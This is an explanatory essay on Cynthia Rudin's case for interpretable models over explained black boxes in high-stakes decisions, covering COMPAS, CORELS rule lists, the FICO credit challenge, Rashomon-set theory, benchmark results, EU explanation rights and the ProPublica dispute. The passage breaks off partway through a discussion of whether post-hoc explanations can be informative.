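# Interpretable Models or Explained Black Boxes: Cynthia Rudin's Argument and the Debate over Opaque AI

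## What did Cynthia Rudin argue in 2019, and against whom?

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate who will be arrested again, and hospitals to read scans. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that nobody outside the company that owns the model, and sometimes nobody at all, can follow how it arrives at a prediction. One common response, which researchers call explainable AI, is to keep the opaque model and use a second method to explain its predictions afterwards.

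Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is a mistake. She made the case first in a short workshop paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and then at full length in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argued that when a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can understand in the first place.

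### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. A model can meet one condition without the other. A large neural network with published code is complicated but open, so an outsider knows which variables go in. A short formula that a company guards as a trade secret might be easy to understand if outsiders could see it. A company that wants to keep its formula secret may also have a reason to make it complicated, since a rival could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

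Her example of harm from secrecy is BreezoMeter, a proprietary air-quality model that Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not learn what had gone wrong.

The builder of an interpretable model constrains its form so that people can follow it. The constraint might be a limit on the number of terms, or a rule that predicted risk may only rise as some variable rises. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Florida.

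A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box alone and gives a separate account of its predictions. The main varieties are these:

- A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs. For a complicated credit model, the surrogate might be a rule that people behind on their current credit are likelier to default on a new loan.
- A feature attribution estimates how much each input mattered to one prediction. LIME, a popular method, makes small changes to the input and records how the prediction changes. *Interpretable Few-Shot Learning via Linear Distillation* (2019) applies it to handwritten digits, to mark the regions of each image that influenced the classification. SHAP, its best-known rival, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It might tell a loan applicant that her debts took thirty points off her score and her income added ten.
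- A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image. On a chest scan it might highlight one corner of a lung.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified".

### Manholes in Manhattan

Rudin came to her view through work on the New York power grid. Early in her career, at Columbia University, she worked with the power company Con Edison to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. About 1% of Manhattan's manholes did so every year, she recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*. The data were a mess of free-text trouble tickets, accounting records from the 1890s and reports from a new inspection programme.

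She tried a black box first. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says it was "a disaster" because it led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. So she switched to very small models that she could show to the company's engineers. One of them depended on the number of neutral cables. The engineers told her that this variable should not be in the model, and they were right, because the database had a flaw.

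Rudin reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading a model, finding the fault in the data, fixing it and refitting the model improved the predictions. The most accurate models this process produced were small and had meaningful variables.

It is a good story, but it covers one project, told by the person who ran it, and she doesn't quantify the gain. It also supports looking inside a model more strongly than it supports her way of doing so, because a feature attribution might have pointed to the neutral cables too. Rudin partly concedes this. She mentions a neural network for X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, "or even an explainable model".

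### The people she was answering

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The announcement included a chart showing methods becoming less accurate as they become easier to understand. Rudin objected that the chart wasn't drawn from data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that anyone could draw a fair one. She asked whether it would compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, and why it would hold the dataset fixed, when the practical advantage of understanding a model is that you can go back and improve the data.

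She also criticized the wave of research on explaining black boxes, which she dates to about 2017. She wrote that much of it came from people who knew little about interpretable models, a field that goes back at least to the early 1990s, and whose goal was "to produce a conference paper, rather than to solve a real problem". Other people wanted neither interpretable models nor explanations. She told Quanta Magazine that listeners used to come up after her talks to insist that careful testing was enough.

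Rudin's argument also concerned lawmakers. European data-protection rules had prompted discussion of a "right to an explanation". It was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, so a company could perhaps comply by supplying a bad one.

### The five charges

Rudin first argues that it is a myth that an understandable model must predict less accurately, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income rather than raw pixels or sound. She then argues that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even a surrogate model that matches every output of the black box might use quite different variables.

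She then says that even correct explanations leave out too much. Her example is a picture that a network mislabelled as a cat. A saliency map shows which part of the picture affected the label but not what the network did with that part, so it doesn't explain the mistake. Researchers mostly publish such maps for correctly labelled pictures, where this omission is easy to miss. When the map highlights the ears and the label is "cat", readers fill in the reasoning themselves.

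She makes a related complaint about counterfactuals. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant to cut her debt by $5,000 and raise her savings by half, or to find a job that pays $500 more a week. The useful answer is whichever is easier for the applicant, which the bank doesn't know. This complaint seems weaker to me, since the bank could list several options. But an applicant who had the whole formula could work out her easiest option without relying on the bank's guess.

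The last two charges rest on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that US courts and jails use to estimate whether a person will offend again. Software made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, converts answers to a 137-item questionnaire into risk scores from 1 to 10. Some items cover criminal history, and others cover matters such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. In a draft study for a New Mexico jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) reports that hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS. The company has published which variables enter each scale but keeps the weights secret.

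COMPAS is an odd example for an argument about machine learning, because experts designed it by hand. It is a black box only because the company keeps it secret, so publishing it would fix that without a new model. Rudin thinks the published model would count as interpretable.

Her fourth charge is that black-box scores are hard to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to factor that in herself. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) explain the difficulty in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. A judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for age or past crimes cannot work out how many to take off for a new drug-treatment programme. She can either ignore the score or more or less defer to it, in which case the decision rests on a score that was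 supposed to be advisory.

Rudin reproduces a points system that predicts arrest within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 0 means 26.9%. A judge who thinks the treatment programme matters about as much as being 40 or older can subtract a point and read off the new risk. She may still make this adjustment badly, and Rudin, Wang and Coker discuss limits on such adjustments, such as allowing them only to lower the risk.

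### How many inputs does COMPAS have?

The fifth charge is that complicated models make human error more likely. The workshop paper mentioned typing errors only in passing, but the 2019 article made them a separate charge. The argument is that if a clerk gets each entry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a form with *n* entries contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 130 entries and an error rate of 1%, that probability is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

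The company, equivant, disputes the number of entries. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier critique, it wrote that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used to predict risk, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker again described COMPAS as using up to 137 variables when they published *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* in 2020. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues conceded that the violent-recidivism scale uses at most 26 of the 137.

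Their own table of the scales gives the same total of 26 for general recidivism. Each scale also uses the person's current age and age at first arrest, which makes 28. The sum then comes out rather differently:

| What one counts | Entries | Forms with at least one error, at 1% per entry |
|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire, in Rudin's example | 130 | 73% |
| Items behind one recidivism scale, plus two ages | 28 | 25% |
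| equivant's count | 6 | 6% |
| The three-rule model (age, sex, priors) | 3 | 3% |

The company's count of six seems to treat a whole group of questions as one input. Severson lists five inputs for the violent scale in the same way, and three of them are subscales built from many answers. But clerks type in the individual answers, so 28 is the better count for this purpose. With 28 inputs, Rudin's 73% falls to about a quarter, which is still eight times the figure for the three-rule model.

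Even a quarter is uncertain, because the 1% rate is an assumption and many slips would leave the final score unchanged. Rudin and colleagues did find people in Florida with long criminal histories and low scores, but because the formula is secret, they could not tell whether these were mistakes. Documented errors include the case of a Mr Rodríguez, described in the commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, who was denied parole because of one. Transparent scores can go wrong too. Rudin and colleagues mention one such failure that led to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

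Transparency offers a better chance of catching the mistake. Jackson and Mendoza answered that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that this access does not extend to the person being scored. They had also found that COMPAS scores seemed to vary with age along a curve, although the company's guide for practitioners gave a straight-line formula. When the company called the guide's description informal, they objected that it was an equation.

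### What counts as interpretable?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already rejected the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that people know an interpretable model when they see one. He found that "interpretable" covers several different ideas. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that mathematicians can prove things about the training procedure.

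A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of terms, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow than an enormous decision tree. A weight with a plain meaning can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable.

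Rudin largely agrees but does not see this as a problem. She writes that there can "never be a single definition" because each domain needs its own. For tables of data, limiting a model to a few terms is often a sensible standard, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. That standard is useless for photographs of birds, so the model's builder has to find another. Researchers already accept many measures of accuracy, and she sees no reason they should not accept many measures of interpretability.

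This is reasonable, but if the definition changes with the problem, the claim that an interpretable model will usually suffice becomes easier to satisfy and harder to refute.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, try for a general definition all the same. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into terms the user understands. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

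τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

You understand a model in this sense if translating the input and working out the answer yourself gives the same result as running the model and translating its answer. Suppose a model classifies numerals as odd or even. You understand it if you can translate its input features into "is it a one?" and "is it red?", judge the parity yourself, and always match the model.

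On this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees, because the two routes might agree on some inputs but not on others. Checking every possible input is infeasible. An image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. That is fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though Barbiero and colleagues say it is more. They propose compressing the input into a few human-understandable concepts and checking those.

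The definition fits Rudin's view that interpretability is relative to a domain, since someone still has to supply *h* and τ. It fits her charge of unfaithfulness less well, because the equation compares only results. A user who always reached the model's answer by a different method would pass, but Rudin wants people to see the calculation the model actually performs.

### Where she accepts black boxes

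Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which she considers the two main reasons for wanting to understand a model. She allows that a black box can help during development even in high-stakes work, for instance by showing what level of accuracy is achievable. She also suggests a possible legal mandate that would bar a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

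She still made exceptions in August 2026. She told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine where nobody minds much if things go wrong, as in advertising or labelling pictures of dogs. They are also fine where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines the organs in a medical image and a human then fixes the outline. She treats large language models as an open problem, because nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for them.

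Rudin conceded in 2018 that some field might need a complete black box for high-stakes decisions, but she had not yet come across such a field.

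## Does a model that people can understand have to be less accurate?

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence that an understandable model need not be less accurate is the three-rule list that CORELS found in the Florida data. The list uses a person's age, sex and prior offences to predict whether they will be arrested again.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared rule lists produced by CORELS with COMPAS, the proprietary risk score, on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County. They split the records into ten parts and tested on each part a rule list fitted to the other nine. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new crime. Results varied by nearly two points from one part to the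 next, so the two were about equally accurate.

The 66.5% comes from ten fits, each of which produced its own list, and not from the exact list that Rudin prints. Most of the lists had three rules, with slightly different age limits, and about three in ten had a fourth rule. CORELS also had an advantage over COMPAS because it learned from Broward County's own records, while experts designed COMPAS by hand. But random forests, a black-box method that averages many decision trees, learned from the same records and did no better than CORELS. CORELS and COMPAS also tie at a low accuracy, since both are wrong about roughly one person in three.

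The two even make similar mistakes, wrongly flagging black defendants more often than white ones. With the rule list, anyone can see a likely reason. The rules depend on age and past offences, and the black defendants in these data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

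λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an additional rule must cut the training error by at least one percentage point, or about 62 people in a training set of 6,200. Angelino and colleagues used λ = 0.005 in their test against COMPAS.

Finding the best list is hard because about 122 candidate conditions make some 25 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and scores each by its errors plus a penalty for its rules. Later rules cannot undo earlier errors, so if the first two rules already score worse than the best complete list found so far, the algorithm discards every list that begins that way. It usually finds the best list in seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list beats it.

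The proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions, but it is still useful. Older methods add one condition at a time without revising earlier ones. When such a model predicts badly, nobody can tell whether the simple form was too restrictive or the search missed a better model.

### The credit challenge

Rudin's second example, this time against strong black boxes, comes from a 2018 contest. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, each described by 23 variables. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did. Rudin writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, because they had not expected anyone to manage the task with an interpretable model.

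Rudin's team entered an interpretable model anyway. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) reasoned that each of the 23 variables was already meaningful on its own, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. Their model sorts the variables into ten groups, such as past delinquency, and assigns each variable points according to the range its value falls in. For example, an outside agency's risk estimate adds 1.799 points if it is below 64 and subtracts 1.094 if it is above 80. The model converts each group's points into a probability of default, then weights and combines the ten probabilities. The entry won a FICO award.

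Chen, Lin and colleagues later published a full comparison over ten test splits in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). They ran the rival methods once on the original variables and once on the ranges they had made for their own model.

| Model | Accuracy with the team's ranges | Accuracy with original variables |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% | n/a |
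| XGBoost (adds up many small trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The top four methods differ by less than a point, and results varied by about two points between splits of the data. Dividing the variables into sensible ranges raised most methods' scores by two or three points, so preparing the data mattered more than the choice between the leading algorithms. Rudin had seen the same thing in her work on manholes.

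The inventors of the winning model ran this comparison themselves, which is a reason for some caution. Their model also has 23 variables and ten subscores, which is rather a lot for a person to follow. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows a smaller model, a decision tree with seven end points, which a computer found in eight seconds and which reaches about 72% on the same data.

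Chen and colleagues wondered whether FICO would want a fully interpretable model, conceding in 2018 that such a model "is not usually desirable from a business perspective".

### Why a simple model might be hiding among the good ones

Rudin doesn't claim that the world is simple. Her explanation is that finite, noisy data cannot single out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set of a class of models *F* contains every model that fits nearly as well as the best one:

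{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ }.

With θ = 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best.

These models can disagree about which variables matter. In their 2024 overview, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time in the FICO data and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the outside risk estimate raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees but by only 2% for logistic regression, which depended mostly on how much of their credit limit people had used. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that Breiman took such disagreements as a warning to statisticians, because two statisticians could fit the same data and reach different conclusions about nature. The warning applies to interpretable models too. A credit officer can read the seven-ended tree, but she shouldn't conclude that it shows the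 causes of default.

Rudin draws a more optimistic conclusion. Noise in the data leaves many models almost equally accurate. Simple models are spread throughout the space of possible models, since a small decision tree can often approximate a large one fairly well. If the almost equally accurate models fill enough of that space, some of them will probably be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this into theorems. They take a simple class *F*₁ inside a complicated class *F*₂, both finite, and assume that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complicated model's. "True error" here means the expected error on new cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

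*L*(*f*₂\*) − *b*√[(log|*F*₁| + log(2/ε)) / 2*n*] ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*₁) ≤ *L*(*f*₂\*) + γ + *b*√[log(1/ε) / 2*n*].

Here *L*(*f*₂\*) is the true error of the best complicated model, *L̂*(*f̂*₁) is the training error of the best-fitting simple one, *n* is the number of training cases and *b* is the largest possible loss on one case. The square roots shrink as *n* grows. With 10,000 cases, *b* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand one is about 1.2 percentage points. So a search among the simple models will find one whose training error is about the same as the best complicated model's true error.

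But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is the main thing a sceptic would dispute. Semenova and colleagues say this assumption cannot be verified, because nobody can compute the true errors.

They next ask when it is likely to hold, and imagine drawing the simple class at random from the complicated one. If 1% of the complicated models are good, a random draw of 500 has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one good model. If only one in a million is good, the chance is about 0.05%. In this setting, the chance depends heavily on the size of the Rashomon set. They admit that the setting is artificial, because nobody chooses rule lists at random.

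Another theorem doesn't rely on the lottery. It assumes that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly, and that every good complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ. If we pack the Rashomon set with balls of radius δ that don't overlap, each ball contains a simple model. A larger set has room for more balls, so it contains more simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition. If every good complicated model has a close simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and that neighbour must be nearly as accurate however small the Rashomon set is. A large set provides more simple models to choose from. Rudin and colleagues think the condition generally holds for tables of data, because small trees approximate big ones. These theorems also use "simple" in a technical sense. In the lottery version it refers only to a class with fewer members,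 so a class of five hundred neural networks would qualify.

The experiments are perhaps more persuasive. Semenova, Rudin and Parr fitted models of increasing complexity, such as deeper trees, to 52 public datasets. Every time, the error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of models that were nearly as good as the best began to shrink. They also found that different algorithms tend to perform alike when the Rashomon set is large. A practical test is therefore to run several standard methods on a dataset. If they perform about equally well, it is probably worth looking for an interpretable model.

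### Where noise comes in

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why such near-ties are so common in data about people, starting with the role of chance. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he happens to find a job, which no database records in advance.

If a model misclassifies 10% of cases and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random, its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single case, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove that random flipping always raises this variance, as long as it affects fewer than half the labels. Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who tests her model on held-out data will notice the problem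 and move to a simpler class of models. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best. Semenova, Chen and colleagues show this on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under further assumptions.

One step in this argument is a human decision. The argument explains why a sensible analyst with noisy data ends up with simpler models than she started with, but it doesn't prove that those models are as accurate as the best black box, since random forests and XGBoost have their own ways of limiting overfitting.

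The theory also has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. When a complicated function determines the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny. For images and text, the 2024 overview recommends the neural networks designed for such data.

The noiseless case applies to explainable AI because a surrogate model has to imitate a black box, whose outputs contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in approximating a black box, even where there is none in predicting the real outcome. It may be easier, for example, to replace a black-box credit model with an interpretable one than to explain the original.

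### What the benchmarks find

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* makes the broad claim that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most noisy tabular datasets. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), who were promoting a different method, reported more mixed results in *XNNTAB* after testing several models on seven public datasets. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every category equal weight, with 1 as a perfect score.

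| Dataset | Better of logistic regression and a decision tree | XGBoost | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Adult | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Spambase | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Car | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| Covertype | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Gesture | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |

The gap between the simple models and XGBoost is 0.015 on Churn and Credit and 0.19 on Gesture. This roughly fits Rudin's account. The three smallest gaps are in predicting customers leaving a bank, bad credit risks and people's incomes, all of which involve plenty of chance. The two largest are on physical measurements of gestures and forests. Seven datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but the gap on Gesture counts against the claim that the trade-off is always a myth.

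XNNTab, the method in the last column, nearly closes that gap, and Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable. It trains an ordinary neural network, splits the network's internal signals into separate features, and predicts from a weighted sum of those features. A second program looks for a rule that describes the cases in which each feature is most active. One feature in the Adult data gets the rule "female, 18 or younger, working at most 24 hours a week", but only 24% of the cases that strongly activate the feature fit that rule. Predictions on Adult use about 29 active features on average. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they find the rules after training and that some features get none. By Rudin's standards the rules are post-hoc explanations, so XNNTab's score is weak evidence that an interpretable model can match a black box on Gesture.

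Elhadri and colleagues may also overstate how much accuracy simple models lose, because the ones they tested included neither an optimised rule list nor an additive model like the one that won at FICO. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a clear ranking when the task was to predict a number. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each variable, came out on top with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Linear models came last, so a black box that beats linear regression has beaten the weakest interpretable competitor. When the task was to choose between two categories, most of the methods overlapped in performance.

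Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their study cannot show how much less accurate interpretable models are, if at all. They cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as "strong evidence against the presumed trade-off", but note that it covers only that family of models. They also found that the methods that do the most to keep a model small take much longer to train, though this hardly matters to a bank that fits a credit model once a year.

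### Birds that look like other birds

For images, Rudin takes her standard of interpretability from the way birdwatchers justify an identification, by pointing to parts of the bird. Her group's prototype networks, nicknamed "this looks like that", imitate this. During training, the network selects patches of training photographs as prototypes for each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it does the following:

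- It compares parts of the photograph with each stored prototype and computes similarity scores.
- It multiplies each score by a weight that it learned in training.
- It adds up the results for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

A user can see which patches matched and how much each one contributed. The network calculates its prediction from these scores, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. In her 2019 article, Rudin reports, without giving figures, that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks her group built them from, though harder to train.

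The weak point is the similarity score. A conventional deep network still turns each patch into a string of numbers, and the score compares those numbers. Patches with similar numbers don't necessarily look alike to a person. Even when they do, the user can't tell whether the network matched the colour of the feathers, their texture or the blur behind them. This is close to Rudin's complaint about saliency maps, which show which part of an image a network used but not what it did with that part. A prototype network shows more, because users can inspect the final sum, but the comparison of patches, which a birdwatcher would most want to check, remains a black box.

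### Should anyone have to prove that a black box is necessary?

If interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes, Rudin thinks the law should reflect that. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. Inventors of interpretable models would lose licence fees, so she suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She concedes that too broad a ban might drive companies out of useful work.

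People can disagree about whether two models are equally accurate. On the FICO data, the decision tree with seven leaves scores about 72% and XGBoost scores 73.2%. A regulator could call that a tie because results vary by more than this between test splits, but a lender could reply that 1.2 points means 12,000 more correct decisions on a million applications.

Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would at least have to try those methods, but they could easily make the comparison misleading. A lender could truthfully report 69.9% for logistic regression on the original FICO variables beside 73.2% for XGBoost on carefully prepared ones. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep companies careful, but critics would need the data to redo the comparison.

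By 2024, Rudin and colleagues wanted interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allowed exceptions where nobody needs a reason for the decision, where building an interpretable model isn't practical, and where a black box is 100% accurate. Their example of a task where a black box could be 100% accurate is finding lesions in medical images, but that level of accuracy seems optimistic.

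European law instead restricts some automated decisions and requires explanations of others. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. Article 15 gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led to a woman being refused a mobile-phone contract. The court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and held that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might suffice. This is the counterfactual explanation that Rudin considers inadequate.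 Article 86 of the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems are still being phased in, adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. None of these provisions requires a lender to find out whether a simpler model would have done as well.

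## Are explanations of a black box reliable, and do they help the people who use them?

### "Explanations must be wrong"

If a lender keeps its black box, a refused applicant has to rely on whatever explanation the lender gives her. Rudin thinks she shouldn't. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself, and people could throw the black box away.
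2. So if people still need the black box, the explanation differs from it somewhere, and there the explanation is wrong.
3. The user cannot tell where.
4. So she cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

The weak step in Rudin's argument is inferring that an explanation is wrong because it differs from the model. The statement "This model never uses income" leaves out almost everything about the model, yet it can be true for every applicant, and someone who suspects that the lender refused her for earning too little would want to know it. Rudin's argument works against a surrogate model, which is supposed to imitate the whole black box, but not against a true statement of limited scope.

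The third premise is also too strong. Rudin's example is a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. The applicant already has the black box's decision, so anyone can run the surrogate on her application and see whether the two agree. If they disagree, the lender has no explanation to give her, but everyone can tell. The harder problem is the 90% of cases where they agree, because the surrogate may still be using different variables from the black box.

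It is still reasonable to demand some way to check where an explanation holds. An auditor with access to the model can check the claim about income by looking at the list of inputs, though she should also ask whether another input, such as postcode, acts as a proxy for income. If the model is secret, an outsider can't check even the list of inputs.

### ProPublica and the missing variables

Rudin's main example is a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the secret risk score, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The regression estimated each person's chance of getting a medium or high score instead of a low one. Its inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

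Black defendants were estimated to be 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony and has no prior or later offences. Under the published coefficients, his chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black.

Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate model, a simple imitation of COMPAS. On her reading, ProPublica built an imitation that used race and then accused COMPAS of using race, which doesn't follow. A score could depend only on age and fall steadily between 25 and 45. ProPublica's regression puts everyone in that range into one band. If the black defendants in the band are younger on average, they will have higher scores on average, and the regression can only account for this through race. It would imitate the score fairly well but be wrong about how the score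 works.

Rudin and colleagues tried to show that something like this had happened. They reasoned that people with no record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible raw score for their age, so the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age should show what age alone contributes. They found that this edge falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that, whereas it would be straight if age had a linear effect. After subtracting this curve, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

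They overstate one point when they describe ProPublica as assuming a linear effect of age. The published regression uses three age bands, which is crude but not linear. They also didn't have the answers to any of the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on drug use, and they admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

ProPublica also did not present its regression as a reconstruction of the COMPAS formula. It wrote that the purpose was to "test racial disparities in the score", and one of the inputs was whether the person reoffended later, which COMPAS could not have known. But ProPublica invited Rudin's reading by writing in its main article that the test had "isolated the effect of race", which no regression could do without the missing questionnaire answers. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US courts' website,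 concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

ProPublica's best-known finding is a count that doesn't use the regression, so it holds whatever the formula contains. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, objected to combining medium and high scores, but ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the gap was wider with the company's own cut-off. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age is just as "unfair" by this measure, which is a fair point about the measure but doesn't dispute the count.

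The age curve that Rudin and colleagues drew is itself a post-hoc explanation of a black box. They fitted it to the black box's outputs and cannot verify it, but it was useful because it cast doubt on the straight-line formula in the company's own guide. Their claim was narrow, and anyone with the real formula could check it.

### Can an explanation of one decision tell you much about the model?

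Much of the technical evidence against saliency maps is several years old. In her 2019 article, Rudin printed two maps for a single photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because such maps tend to highlight edges, which don't change with the label. A year earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had found that explanation methods could produce reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, count this among the evidence they must answer.

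A defender could reply that those were bad methods and that better ones will come. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, argue that for complicated models no better method of the same kind will help. They start from what a user knows beforehand, which is only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The model's prediction for one person rules out every function that gives a different answer for her. A useful explanation should narrow the field further. They call it informative if

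Rad(*F*_explain) < Rad(*F*_predict).

*F*_predict contains the functions that agree with the model's prediction for this person, and *F*_explain contains those that also yield the same explanation. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. So an informative explanation leaves a less flexible set of candidate functions.

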